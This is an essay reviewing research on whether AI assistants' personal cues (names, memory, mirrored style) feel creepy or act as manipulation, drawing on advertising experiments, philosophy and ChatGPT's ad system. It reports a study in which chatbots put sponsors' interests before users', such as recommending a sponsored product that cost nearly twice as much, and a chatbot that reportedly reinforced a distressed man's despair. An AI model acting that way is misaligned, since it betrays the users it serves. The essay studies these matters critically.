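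The survey had 1,341 respondents, about three-quarters of them women. They imagined that a friend whose judgement they trusted had just met someone "creepy", and rated how likely that person was to show each of 44 behaviours and characteristics, on a scale from 1 to 5. Watching the friend before approaching scored 4.55, touching the friend frequently scored 4.24, and asking for personal details about the friend's family scored 4.09. The questions were about people, but watching someone and collecting details about their family also fairly describes how online advertising works.

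The evidence for the ambiguity theory is mixed. Respondents agreed strongly that creepy people make them uncomfortable because they can't predict what those people will do (average 4.33). But asked whether they usually understand a creepy person's intentions, they averaged 2.96, almost exactly neutral. McAndrew and Koehnke count this as support, though their theory suggests people should have disagreed. The survey also shows only what people associate with the word "creepy", since respondents didn't meet a creepy person as part of the study.

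In *A Theory of Creepy*, Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky, two specialists in privacy law, argued that creepy uses of data often break no law and cause no obvious harm, but clash with social norms, which change more slowly than technology. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that someone in a household is pregnant, and ads for baby products start to appear. In another, a person phones a friend about a broken television, and shortly afterwards the manufacturer calls to offer help. The customer might welcome the offer but has no idea how the company knew.

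Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, turned these ideas into a questionnaire. They showed people a video in which someone's computer freezes. The person starts texting a friend for help, but before they can send the message, a stranger calls and describes the exact problem. Viewers then rated 14 statements from 1 to 7, and Langer and König kept the ten that worked best. Five of these, such as "During this situation, I had a queasy feeling", measure unease. The other five, such as "I did not know exactly how to behave in this situation", measure confusion.

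The two halves of the scale, confusion and unease, tend to rise together but are distinct. In a study of 153 people, mostly students, viewers who found the situation more transparent were less confused (a correlation of −0.34) but not significantly less uneasy (−0.14). This is only a correlation, and everyone watched the same video, but it suggests that explaining how a company knew something could reduce people's confusion without reducing their unease.

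Langer and König also tested the scale on the street. A man or a woman approached 128 people, by day or late in the evening, and asked them to rate the encounter. People found it creepier at night, as expected, but they also found the woman creepier than the man. By contrast, 95% of McAndrew and Koehnke's respondents thought a creepy person was more likely to be male. The study used only one experimenter of each sex, so the difference may have more to do with those two people than with men and women in general. Even so, people's beliefs about what they find creepy don't reliably predict their reactions.

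Dana's reaction may not be creepiness in this sense. If she remembers the conversation and knows that the assistant has a memory, she has little reason to be puzzled by the line. She would probably score high on unease and low on confusion, and "tactless" might describe the line better than "creepy". But many people in the study by Wang and colleagues hadn't known that ChatGPT had a memory. To someone like that, the same line could be as baffling as the call from the television company.

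### What the advertising experiments found

Most experiments on creepy personalization use ads. In 2008, White, Zahay and colleagues tested highly personalized marketing emails in two experiments. People were less willing to take up an offer when it closely matched their personal details and the company didn't explain why. The researchers attributed this to reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure on your freedom to choose. The effect appeared mainly among people who saw little use in the service.

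Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) studied 2,892 online ad campaigns. In each, some people saw the ad and a randomly chosen control group saw something else. Both groups then reported in a survey how likely they were to buy the product. Ads that matched the content of the page increased people's intention to buy, and so did obtrusive ads, such as those that play video or float over the page. But ads that were both matched and obtrusive worked less well than ads that were only one or the other. The drop was largest among people who refused to state their income and for more private kinds of product, so Goldfarb and Tucker suspected that privacy concerns were responsible.

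That explanation is plausible, but the advertisers, not the researchers, chose which ads to make obtrusive and where to put them, and campaigns that put obtrusive ads on matching websites may have differed in other ways. More importantly for the intrusion view, an advertiser doesn't need to know anything about you to put a car ad on a car website. If these ads made people worry about their privacy, they did so without using personal information. A bad reaction to an ad is therefore weak evidence that the advertiser has broken a privacy norm.

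In experiments on social media advertising, Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015) found that people were more inclined to click on a more personalized ad if the company had collected their information openly. When the company had collected it covertly, greater personalization made them feel vulnerable and less inclined to click. Signs that the company was trustworthy could offset this.

An assistant's memory doesn't fit neatly into either category. Dana typed everything in herself, so the collection itself was open, but she didn't choose what ChatGPT kept. She also may not have seen it save a memory, because the notice didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tested ChatGPT.

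In *Technically feasible, ethically questionable*, Krause and Groeppel-Klein compared several of these factors in seven experiments on digital eavesdropping, their term for ads that seem to draw on conversations near a phone. They describe the practice as legal and technically possible, though there is still debate about how common it is. In one experiment, 359 people watched a video in which someone told a friend about a dating app and then saw an ad for it. Viewers rated the ad 4.20 for creepiness on Langer and König's seven-point scale when the conversation had taken place aloud near a phone, and 3.26 when it had taken place in a message chat.

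The paper presents the chat version as ordinary retargeting, in which ads follow what people have done online. This is a strange baseline, because most people would be unhappy to learn that an advertiser was reading their private messages. The experiment shows that people find it creepier when a company uses something they said aloud than when it uses something they typed to a friend. An ad based on a shoe they had looked at in an online shop might have seemed less creepy than either.

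The difference disappeared in the one experiment where people actually encountered an ad. Before doing some tasks on an iPad, 83 people helped to choose a fan for the laboratory, either by saying their choice aloud or by selecting it on the screen. An ad for that exact fan then appeared in an online newspaper. Creepiness ratings were low and almost identical in the two groups (2.70 and 2.60). Fewer people clicked on the ad after choosing aloud (21% against 38%), but with so few participants this could be chance.

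Among the people who had chosen aloud, those who suspected eavesdropping rated the ad 3.50 for creepiness, compared with 2.02 among those who didn't. Krause and Groeppel-Klein conclude that people must notice the eavesdropping before it can creep them out. That is almost certainly true, although people who are quick to suspect eavesdropping may also be quicker to feel uneasy. It also means that a creepiness questionnaire would not detect the worst cases, where nobody notices the eavesdropping.

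In another experiment, more accurate ads felt creepier. The 252 participants imagined telling a friend in a café about furniture they wanted, then seeing an ad for a red leather sofa. They found the ad creepiest if they had been talking about that sofa, less creepy if they had mentioned a grey armchair, and least creepy if they had mentioned a white desk. The result held with a real retailer and with a different type of product. A more accurate ad is also better evidence that someone was listening, so better personalization can increase unease, whereas the service view implies that it should reduce it.

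In the last experiment, with 480 people, those who saw an infographic explaining how phones listen to conversations and use them to choose ads found the ad creepier than those who didn't see it. Finding the ad creepier went with a worse opinion of it and fewer clicks. But the infographic told people that their phones were spying on them, which was unlikely to reassure them. An explanation of a less invasive practice could have had a different effect. Creepiness discouraged clicking less among people who found the ad very practical. Krause and Groeppel-Klein's analysis of this was exploratory, but the result agrees with what White and colleagues found about useful services.

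Wayne Hoyer, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and three colleagues at the University of Bern measured more directly how personalized ads affect willingness to buy. Their three studies had 1,800 participants, according to *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, published by the McCombs School of Business. Some participants saw ads for headphones or trainers that were targeted to them, for example by appearing shortly after they had talked about the product. Personalized ads nearly doubled people's sense of being under surveillance. Each extra point of reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, went with a drop of about half a point in willingness to buy on a seven-point scale.

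Ambiguity and surveillance together explained 75% of the discomfort people reported. This is weaker support for the ambiguity theory than it sounds, because the same people rated all three, and "I feel watched" and "I feel uncomfortable" are nearly the same complaint. The half-point drop is also an association between answers, so some people may have resisted the ad because they didn't want the trainers.

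The researchers then tried to repair the damage with explanations of how the company used data, assurances of good intentions, discounts, charitable donations and pictures of kittens. The kittens and the money helped somewhat, but even the best remedies did little to increase people's willingness to buy. If the advertiser had broken a privacy norm through the way it got the data, improving the customer's mood with pictures of kittens would not change that.

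### From ads to assistants

The biggest difference between these experiments and Dana's dinner is where the information came from. Advertisers usually infer what people want by tracking them, so people have to guess how the advertiser knew. With an assistant, the user has usually stated the fact themselves, which should remove much of that uncertainty.

This contrast is weaker when the assistant works things out for itself. Gemini can draw conclusions from receipts and photos. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed didn't remember telling ChatGPT directly about being blind, and thought it had picked this up from material they had uploaded. Even "since you're cooking for one" is an inference, because Dana never said she was eating alone. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of information also cover what others can infer from it. For example, a receipt for a meal for two may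 be harmless, but someone with many people's receipts could find those who went from buying two meals to one and infer that they had probably broken up with a partner.

People also ask assistants for help, whereas they see ads without asking for them. Experiments by White and colleagues and by Krause and Groeppel-Klein suggest that unease matters less when something is useful. If so, Dana should tolerate more from an assistant helping her with dinner than from a company selling sofas. The advertising results therefore probably exaggerate how much a creepy detail would put her off the recipe.

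An assistant also mentions the personal information it uses. An advertiser would be foolish to tell you that you're seeing a sofa ad because you've just broken up with someone, but assistants routinely give reasons like this, and often it helps. "I've left out the pine nuts because of your allergy" gives the sort of reason that was missing from White and colleagues' emails. But "since you're cooking for one after the break-up" also gives a reason, and Dana is upset at hearing it, though she understands why she got a recipe for one.

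She can at least ask the assistant how it knew or tell it to drop the subject, which she can't do with a banner ad. She can also respond in ways that advertising research rarely measures. An ad that puts someone off loses the company a click or a sale, but someone put off by an assistant may keep using it and tell it less. *Creepiness* (Rajaobelina et al., 2021) examined loyalty, a more relevant outcome, in a study of customers and chatbots, but it came out a year before ChatGPT. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues had started using ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build up a picture of them, and now has to explain the same medical conditions in every new session.

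## The view that personal cues are a means of manipulation

The person who stopped logging in to ChatGPT had noticed something they disliked and acted on it. Critics who call personal cues manipulative worry more about people who notice nothing wrong. Someone like Dana, who enjoys hearing her name and feels that the assistant knows her, may tell it more and take its advice more readily. If so, her comfort doesn't rule out manipulation, because it may be what makes her easier to influence.

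Whether that amounts to manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; major revision March 2026) begins with ten tactics that one person, Irving, might try on another, Tonya, when argument has failed. He could charm her into wanting to please him, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. All ten could reasonably be called manipulation, and none is rational persuasion or force, but it is hard to find anything else they have in common.

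### Hidden, misleading or careless influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Elsewhere they explain that an influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it.

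Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that to manipulate people is to lead them astray. The manipulator tries to wrongly set at least one of three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Iago does this to Othello, and so does an advertiser who gets viewers to think that a car will make them young and attractive. The manipulator doesn't have to hide anything, but must intend the lever to be set wrongly.

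Michael Klenk, a philosopher who works on digital ethics, also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He thinks of it as careless influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for what they do.

Suppose again that the company behind Dana's assistant earns a commission on a meal kit, and that the assistant recommends the kit in one of these ways:

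- "Honestly, Dana, I'd get the kit."
- "You said in March that you hate cooking for one since the break-up. The kit would help with that."
- "ngl this kit is kind of unreal"

For Susser and his co-authors, manipulation requires hidden influence, but the cue itself can be visible. Dana sees her name, yet they could still call its use manipulation if it makes the advice feel like a friend's and she thinks she chose the kit only for its merits. For Noggle, it would depend on whether the company used her name to make her trust the recommendation more than it deserves. On Klenk's account, it would be enough that the company kept the name in because it sold more kits, without caring whether the kit suited her.

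The remembered remark is different because it can give Dana a reason to buy. If she hates cooking for one, a quick kit may suit her. But the remark could also work by making her miserable again and offering dinner as relief, which Noggle could count as manipulation through emotion. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. The assistant's memory shows exactly where Dana is vulnerable, but the influence is hardly hidden, because she can see what the remark refers to and what product it promotes.

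On Klenk's account, a true and relevant reminder could be manipulative if the company's system picked it only because reminders like it sell kits. That seems harsh when the reminder gives Dana a good reason to buy, but the same system would give her a bad reason if that sold better.

Copied slang is the easiest of these cues to overlook, so it best fits the idea of hidden influence. It would mislead the user in Noggle's sense if the company used it to make her think the assistant was on her side when the assistant was working on commission. If she knows about the commission and just finds the slang funny, it is hard to identify any mistake she has made.

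The accounts differ most on whether a cue can manipulate someone who notices it and knows what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that it can, because nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss and people commonly count them as manipulation. Someone who favours the hidden-influence account can reply that people may notice a tactic without understanding how it affects them or knowing the intention behind it. That reply covers Dana's case as long as she doesn't know about the commission, but it doesn't cover guilt trips, which can succeed on someone who knows how they work and why they are being used.

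The objection that manipulation need not be hidden seems right, even though it comes from someone with a rival account. Hiding an influence often makes it more effective, but an open influence can still be manipulative. If manipulation had to be hidden, a company could end it by explaining why its assistant uses people's names. But the practice might be just as manipulative after the explanation if Noggle or Klenk is right.

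### From a familiar voice to a sale

Critics argue that personal cues lead to manipulation in several steps. A name, a memory or a copied style makes the assistant seem like someone the user knows, so she trusts it more. She then tells it more and does more of what it suggests, and the company profits from one or both. Any of these steps could fail, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

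People can feel close to a machine that does very little. Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, and its best-known version repeated parts of users' sentences back to them. He was "startled" by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved. Krook cites this history in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) and adds that early chatbots used people's names to create a false sense of connection.

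The evidence about names is weaker than it looks. Krook quotes a 1994 paper on chatbots as finding that "including the user's string [username] in its answers" helped to keep up an illusion of understanding. Krook added the word in brackets. Programmers call any piece of text a string, so the phrase probably refers to repeating what the user had just typed, which would make the finding early evidence about mirroring rather than names.

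In 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published the classic experiment on whether familiarity leads to trust. They asked 101 people to use a computerised exercise adviser every day for a month. Some got a version designed to build a relationship, for example through small talk and empathy, and others got one that stuck to the task. After four weeks, people liked, respected and trusted the relationship-building adviser more, and were keener to go on using it.

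This evidence is dated because the adviser was nothing like a modern language model. The experiment also tested several social behaviours together, so it can't show the effect of using a person's name or remembering them on its own. But it does show that the effect can outlast the novelty of the first few days. Users' wish to continue is also worth money to any company that relies on subscriptions or advertising, even if nobody takes the advice.

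The evidence on disclosure is more mixed. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies design to act like friends. Many said they told their chatbot more over time, and the researchers think its memory encouraged this, along with its lack of judgement and separation from the user's social circle. One person found it easier to confide in Replika "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you."

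That reason doesn't fit the critics' account, since this person opened up to the chatbot because it was unlike a human. Users also stayed wary of the companies. One shared secrets only in the "medium range" and kept the deepest ones back. These users had chosen a product for companionship, so someone who only wants a recipe may respond less strongly to the same cues.

A rating of trust can't show that a user will comply with an assistant's advice. Dana might call her assistant trustworthy and then ignore its advice about dinner, as people often do with their doctors. Trials of personalized persuasion test compliance more directly.

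Even if every step is real, the total effect may be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a cue raises familiarity by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), and that each later step passes on 0.3 of the change before it. Trust would then rise by 0.09 and compliance by about 0.03. Dana would never notice an effect that small. A company might still find it worth having, since more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Critics can therefore be right about the company's incentive and still exaggerate the effect on any one person.

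### Krook's case against mirroring

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks a chatbot that mirrors a user's emotions does damage before it recommends anything. People tend to like those who mirror their emotions, for example by looking sad at a funeral, because mirroring is a sign of empathy. He thinks this is good only if the empathy is genuine. A chatbot that copies someone's mood displays empathy it doesn't have, so it creates what he calls "a false relationship of trust" and leaves the user open to manipulation.

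He separates trust from trustworthiness, which is whether something deserves to be trusted. The distinction is useful because the assistant can raise Dana's trust by copying her mood, without improving its advice. But it also limits his argument. Dana is probably mistaken if she believes that the assistant cares about her, but if she trusts it to keep nuts out of her dinner and it reliably does, that trust is well placed even if the sympathy is an act. Being open to manipulation is also different from being manipulated, which requires someone to take advantage.

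Krook thinks companies have good reason to use personal cues to manipulate people. They profit when people stay engaged, which gives them an incentive to design chatbots that build rapport. He gives the example of music services, which can infer that a listener is going through a bad break-up and prolong the mood with sad songs, because this keeps the person listening. An assistant with Dana's chat history would have this kind of information without needing to infer it.

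Krook's main case is that of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, also called Eliza, that ran on the open-source model GPT-J. The chatbot reportedly reinforced his despair about the environment, and his widow believes he would still be alive without it. Krook calls this "an almost textbook example of AI manipulation".

The man's death is a poor example of a company profiting from influence. As Krook acknowledges, it did not serve the company's interest in keeping his attention, and it would be difficult to attribute to the chatbot alone because he was already in distress. A chatbot that reinforces whatever mood a user is in can do terrible harm without anyone trying to steer the user. That is a serious product fault, distinct from manipulation and possibly worse.

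Krook's definition of manipulation requires an intention to change someone's decision, and software may not have intentions. He answers that the designers do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a hunter shoots at a deer knowing he will probably hit the king as well. Similarly, designers who set out to build an artificial friend may know it will hold people's attention for hours. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the charge of manipulation then depends on what the designers knew, which outsiders can rarely find out.

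### What ChatGPT's ads draw on

The incentive to learn about users became more concrete on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the person's responses to earlier ads. It gave the example of someone researching recipes, who might see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery.

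The help page OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* set out in October 2026 what the system could use. For everyone who sees ads, it can use the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. If ad personalization is on, it can also use:

- past chats and memory
- the ads a person has hidden or engaged with
- ChatGPT's own personalized replies in the current conversation

The assistant's replies can bring a stored memory into the conversation. If the assistant tells Dana that a recipe is for one because of her break-up, the system can use that sentence when choosing an ad.

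Users can switch off personalization, or stop the system from using past chats and memory, but they have to know to do it. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that ad personalization was on by default in OpenAI's American test. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, although it has since brought ads to Europe.

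Ads can't appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This rule covers only where ads appear, and the help page leaves it unclear whether a health detail in memory, such as Dana's nut allergy, could influence which ad appears under a recipe. Advertisers don't see chats or memories, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

ChatGPT still differs from the commission-earning assistant in the example. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT can't see them unless the user shares one with it. Each ad is labeled, so someone who buys a meal kit from one knows that a company paid to place it, and a menu option explains why the ad appeared.

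The critics' better argument is that a personal cue can help a later ad sell, even if the cue is nowhere near the ad. If her name and a friendly tone lead Dana to tell the assistant more, its memory holds more that could help to choose ads, and those ads may sell better. OpenAI has an interest in ads that work. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and in most campaigns advertisers were bidding for clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), the company told European marketers that they could be useful "in the moments that spur discovery, shape decisions, and lead to purchase."

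OpenAI also says "We don't optimize for time spent", which addresses Krook's worry about engagement more directly than his worry about trust. A company can make money from a short conversation if the user says exactly what she wants to buy. In March OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The company took this as encouraging, and it may be, but a critic who thinks people trust assistants too much would have expected the same result.

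Keeping ads separate from answers matters because models can otherwise put the company's interests before the user's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where those interests conflicted, and most models put the company first in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase in 94%. The results suggest that a company that let advertising into the answers couldn't rely on the model to protect the user. They don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers, and newer models have replaced both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.1.

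### Friends, doctors and shopkeepers

People often use the same cues with each other, and usually nobody minds. A friend uses your name and asks how you're coping since the break-up. A good doctor asks after your mother before turning to your blood pressure, and if this puts you at ease, you may mention something that helps with the treatment. A shopkeeper remembers your usual order, talks the way you talk, and hopes you'll buy something. If using familiarity to increase someone's trust were manipulative, a lot of good manners would be manipulative too.

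Defenders of assistants can add that some influence is unavoidable, because an assistant has to write in some tone and even a cold one affects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers a similar argument about nudges, which are subtle changes in how choices appear, such as putting healthy food at eye level. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Likewise, an assistant's need for some tone doesn't excuse a company for choosing the one that best weakens people's judgement.

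Krook replies to the comparison with humans that chatbots differ in scale and scope. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once and adapt to each of them using signals that a person would miss, such as how fast they type. Scale matters more for the testing it allows than for the number of people reached, because a million harmless greetings are still harmless. A shopkeeper has a rough idea of which customers like a chat, but a company can try two greetings on millions of people and keep whichever sells more, without anyone asking why it works. This is very close to what Klenk means by careless influence.

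The comparison with doctors also fails because doctors have a professional duty to put their patients' well-being first, which is part of why patients can relax when a doctor is friendly. Christakis quotes the privacy researcher Jennifer King, who testified to the US Congress in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model. King also said that companies design these chatbots to maximise engagement. That conflicts with OpenAI's statement about time spent, but her point about duties holds even if OpenAI is right.

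A friend who remembers the date of your exam has kept it in mind among everything else in her life, so remembering it is some evidence that she cares. Software can retrieve the date with almost no effort, and would do so for anyone. If the cue makes Dana feel cared for, she may be drawing a conclusion about the assistant that would be reasonable only about a friend.

The shopkeeper is the hardest case for the critics. He owes his customers no special loyalty and his friendliness is good for business, yet most people don't consider him manipulative. But his customers know he is selling, and they don't usually tell him about their break-ups or ask him which shop to use. An assistant that only sold meal kits would be much like him. When an assistant gives advice on health, work and love and also helps a company sell things, users trust it partly because of conversations in which nobody seemed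 to be selling anything.

### Telling influence from information

The definitions can't settle whether a particular cue manipulates people. For that, an experiment or a company's records would have to answer three questions:

1. Does the cue change what people believe or do?
2. Does it do so in some way other than by informing them?
3. Does the effect serve someone else's end?

Researchers can test whether a personal cue influences people by giving two groups the same advice, one with the cue and one without, and comparing what they go on to believe or do. If the cue has no effect on either, it is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. Asking people whether they liked the cue, or whether they think it influenced them, is a poor substitute for this comparison.

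An effect on behaviour doesn't show that a personal cue is manipulative, because good information affects behaviour too. "I've left out the pine nuts because of your allergy" should make Dana more willing to cook the recipe, with good reason. One way to distinguish information from manipulation is to vary the quality of the advice. A cue that informs people should help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. If hearing her name makes Dana more likely to accept good and bad recipes by the same amount, it isn't helping her judge them.

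Neither Noggle's definition nor Susser and colleagues' depends on whose end the effect serves. Manipulation can benefit the person manipulated, as when parents manipulate children into eating vegetables. The question matters here because the complaint against assistants is mainly about companies, and because a company and its user often want the same thing. If the meal kit is good value, its maker and Dana both gain. A fairer test would offer people two equally good kits, one of them sponsored and twice the price. If more people chose the expensive one when the assistant used their names, the extra money they spent would measure what the cue had cost them.

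## Does using a person's name build trust or lose it?

In April 2025, ChatGPT began calling some users by name unprompted, and several complained on social media. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) quotes a developer who found it "insanely creepy" and was trying to work out how to turn it off. Another user said it felt like "a weird invasion of privacy". Some said they had never told ChatGPT their names.

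ChatGPT also used names in its displayed reasoning, the text that some models write out before they answer. This is probably where one user saw remarks like "Daniel is working through XYZ", which he found odd because ChatGPT was doing the work.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Stop using my personal name*, a user complained that the name from their billing account was appearing in code and documents as well as in chats. When they asked ChatGPT how to disable this, it began its reply with "Great question" and their name, then told them they couldn't fully disable it.

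In another forum post, *Concern About Disrespectful Internal AI Responses and Suggestion for Feedback Escalation System*, a user called Tim said he had asked ChatGPT to use his name because he found it more respectful. He was upset that its displayed reasoning described the request as "amusing".

Many people suspected that OpenAI's 10 April memory upgrade had caused ChatGPT to use their names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that users could opt out of the upgrade or of memory altogether, but he was responding to worries about stored data, not names. According to the technology site Nerdschalk, some people saw their names even with personalization off, and OpenAI had not explained why.

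A month later, Willison (2025) described in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* how he got ChatGPT to print the profile it received at the start of his chats. The profile included the name on his account, after a note that he hadn't indicated what he preferred to be called. This is a likely source of the unexpected names, at least for people with memory on. It doesn't explain the reports from people who had switched memory off, or why ChatGPT started using the names when it did.

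These complaints can't show how common the reaction was, because people who liked hearing their names, or didn't notice, had little reason to post about it.

### Cookies from the professor

The case for using names comes mainly from research on interactions between people. In *What's in a Name?*, Howard, Gengler and Jain (1995) found in three experiments that students were more likely to buy something from a professor who remembered their names.

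*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which students introduced themselves in their first class and later visited the professor one at a time. He greeted some by their full names and others without a name, and made it obvious to the rest that he had forgotten theirs. After a short chat, he mentioned that his wife was selling cookies to raise money for a church charity. Students bought cookies more often, and bought more of them, if he had greeted them by name. Those whose names he had forgotten bought no less than those he had greeted without a name.

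Students might have bought the cookies because they were afraid of a professor with such a good memory. Howard (1997), in *The Name Remembrance Effect*, tested this by putting the cookies in another room for half of the students, so that the professor wouldn't see who bought any. These are the shares of students who bought cookies, as Dolinski reports them:

| | Professor remembered the name | Professor forgot the name |
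|---|---|---|
| He would see the purchase | 92% | 50% |
| He would not see it | 64% | 25% |

Students bought more when their professor would see whether they bought, but his remembering their names raised sales by about 40 percentage points whether or not he would see. Howard and colleagues think students took being remembered as a compliment and wanted to return the favour.

Dolinski's own experiment in a Polish school supports the idea that the benefit goes to whoever remembers the name. A trainee teacher greeted some pupils by name as they left a classroom, and then either she or a colleague asked them to fill in a questionnaire. Pupils returned it sooner if she had used their names and made the request herself, but her greeting made no difference when her colleague asked. She hadn't remembered the names, because someone had written them down for her, but the pupils didn't know that.

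These results are relevant to the criticism that personal cues are manipulative. The professor sold more cookies by using students' names, which had nothing to do with the quality of the cookies and gave no one a better reason to buy. In one of the 1995 experiments, the effect was especially strong among students who had just failed an intellectual task. Few people would object to a church charity using this technique, but a company could use it on customers who were feeling low.

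Names can also increase spending in a restaurant, where staff have no power over the customers. *When and how to call customers by name*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says, summarizes a field experiment by Srinivasa Raja, Cheng and Danaher (2026) at 127 restaurant tables in Australia. When staff used customers' names, average spending rose from $28.67 to $33.64 per person, and the share who accepted an extra they were offered rose from 22.6% to 48.4%. With so few tables, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

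In online experiments that accompanied the restaurant study, using a person's name in every other sentence raised satisfaction by 9.1%, but using it in every sentence cancelled the gain and made people uncomfortable. Using names also backfired in embarrassing situations, such as buying haemorrhoid cream. If the same holds for AI assistants, Dana might like hearing her name when she asks for a recipe but not when she asks about a rash.

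### Names in emails

People rarely think a marketing email includes their name because the sender remembered them, so emails are a better guide to the effect of an automated name. *Personalization in Email Marketing* (Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta, 2018) reports randomized experiments with a test-preparation company, the online marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University. According to Science Says, the samples were 68,088, 1,111,130 and 5,000 emails respectively.

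At the test-preparation company, putting the recipient's name in the subject line had these effects:

- The share of people who opened the email rose from 9.05% to 10.80%.
- The share who became sales leads rose from 0.39% to 0.51%.
- The share who unsubscribed fell from 1.2% to 1.0%.

The 31% relative rise in sales leads amounts to only about 12 more leads per 10,000 emails. Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work* values each lead at about $100, so those 12 would be worth about $1,200 to the company, and adding a name costs almost nothing.

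Sahni and colleagues think the name works by getting people to pay more attention to the rest of the message. One result fits this explanation: the company's discount offer brought in more leads only when the email also had the person's name. But the data are from 2014, and first names in subject lines have since become routine. When a later study tried to repeat the result with university students, it found no benefit from first names.

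*What's in a "Name"?* (2012), an earlier analysis by Sunil Wattal and colleagues of more than 10 million emails from a website to over 600,000 customers, found that people responded badly to being greeted by name. They responded well when the products suited their tastes and the email didn't mention how the firm had used their information. The reaction to names was worse among people who didn't know the firm well, according to Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012). Wattal has also pointed to fears of phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that look trustworthy. That worry applies much less to an assistant someone has chosen to open.

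Sahni and colleagues' evidence is stronger on cause and effect because they randomly assigned who would see a name, while Wattal's team used a statistical model to account for differences between customers. Both results could still be right. A name in a subject line can catch the eye of someone about to ignore the email, while a greeting may come too late to do that. An assistant that says "Here's a quick one for tonight, Dana" is more like the greeting in this respect, because Dana is already reading.

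### The AI doctor that remembered

An experiment by researchers at Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara comes closer to Dana's situation. In *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) had people chat twice, ten days apart, with an online doctor about their risk from Covid-19. They randomly assigned 295 people to a doctor that introduced itself as human, as AI, or as a human assisted by AI, and 223 came back for the second chat.

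All the doctors were really chatbots that followed a script of eight questions about symptoms and behaviour, then gave a diagnosis and recommendations. In the second chat, some doctors used the patient's first name and recalled what the patient had told them before. Others asked again what to call the patient and repeated the questions about medical history.

Penn State's *Patients may not take advice from AI doctors who know their names* reports that patients found an AI doctor more intrusive if it remembered them, and were less likely to follow its advice. When the doctor was presented as human, patients expected to be told apart from other patients and were less likely to comply if they weren't.

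We can't tell from the experiment what effect the name had, because it always came with the medical history. The history may well have mattered more, since plenty of people would be happy for a chatbot to know their first name but not their medical record. The alternative wasn't neutral, because an AI doctor that asks the same questions twice is tiresome whether or not it uses your name. This may be why forgetting did harm here but not in the professor's office.

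The contrast between human and AI doctors is also less certain than it looks. About 78% of the people whose doctor was described as human thought they were talking to an AI. If they had reacted only to what they believed, most of them should have responded as the AI doctor's patients did. The description may have raised their expectations even though they doubted it, but the groups were also small, with about 37 people in each if the 223 were split evenly across three kinds of doctor and two kinds of second chat.

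A scripted bot from 2021 doesn't represent a current assistant well. Dana can question hers and may have used it for months, whereas the patients had talked to their doctor only once.

### The missing experiment

Other chatbot studies have the same problem of combining names with other cues. *In Private, Secure, Conversational FinBots We Trust* (2022) asked 410 people in the UK about descriptions of two banking chatbots. The more sociable one, Emma, could use a customer's preferred name, make small talk and offer encouragement. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users* (2021) compared four chatbots, and those that used people's names also greeted them more elaborately.

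People may trust a chatbot even when it doesn't use their name, though the evidence is slight. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants spent seven days in contact with a human and a language model, and trusted the model more. The model recovered easily even from mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name. But the experiment didn't vary the use of names, so participants might have trusted the model even more if it had remembered their names.

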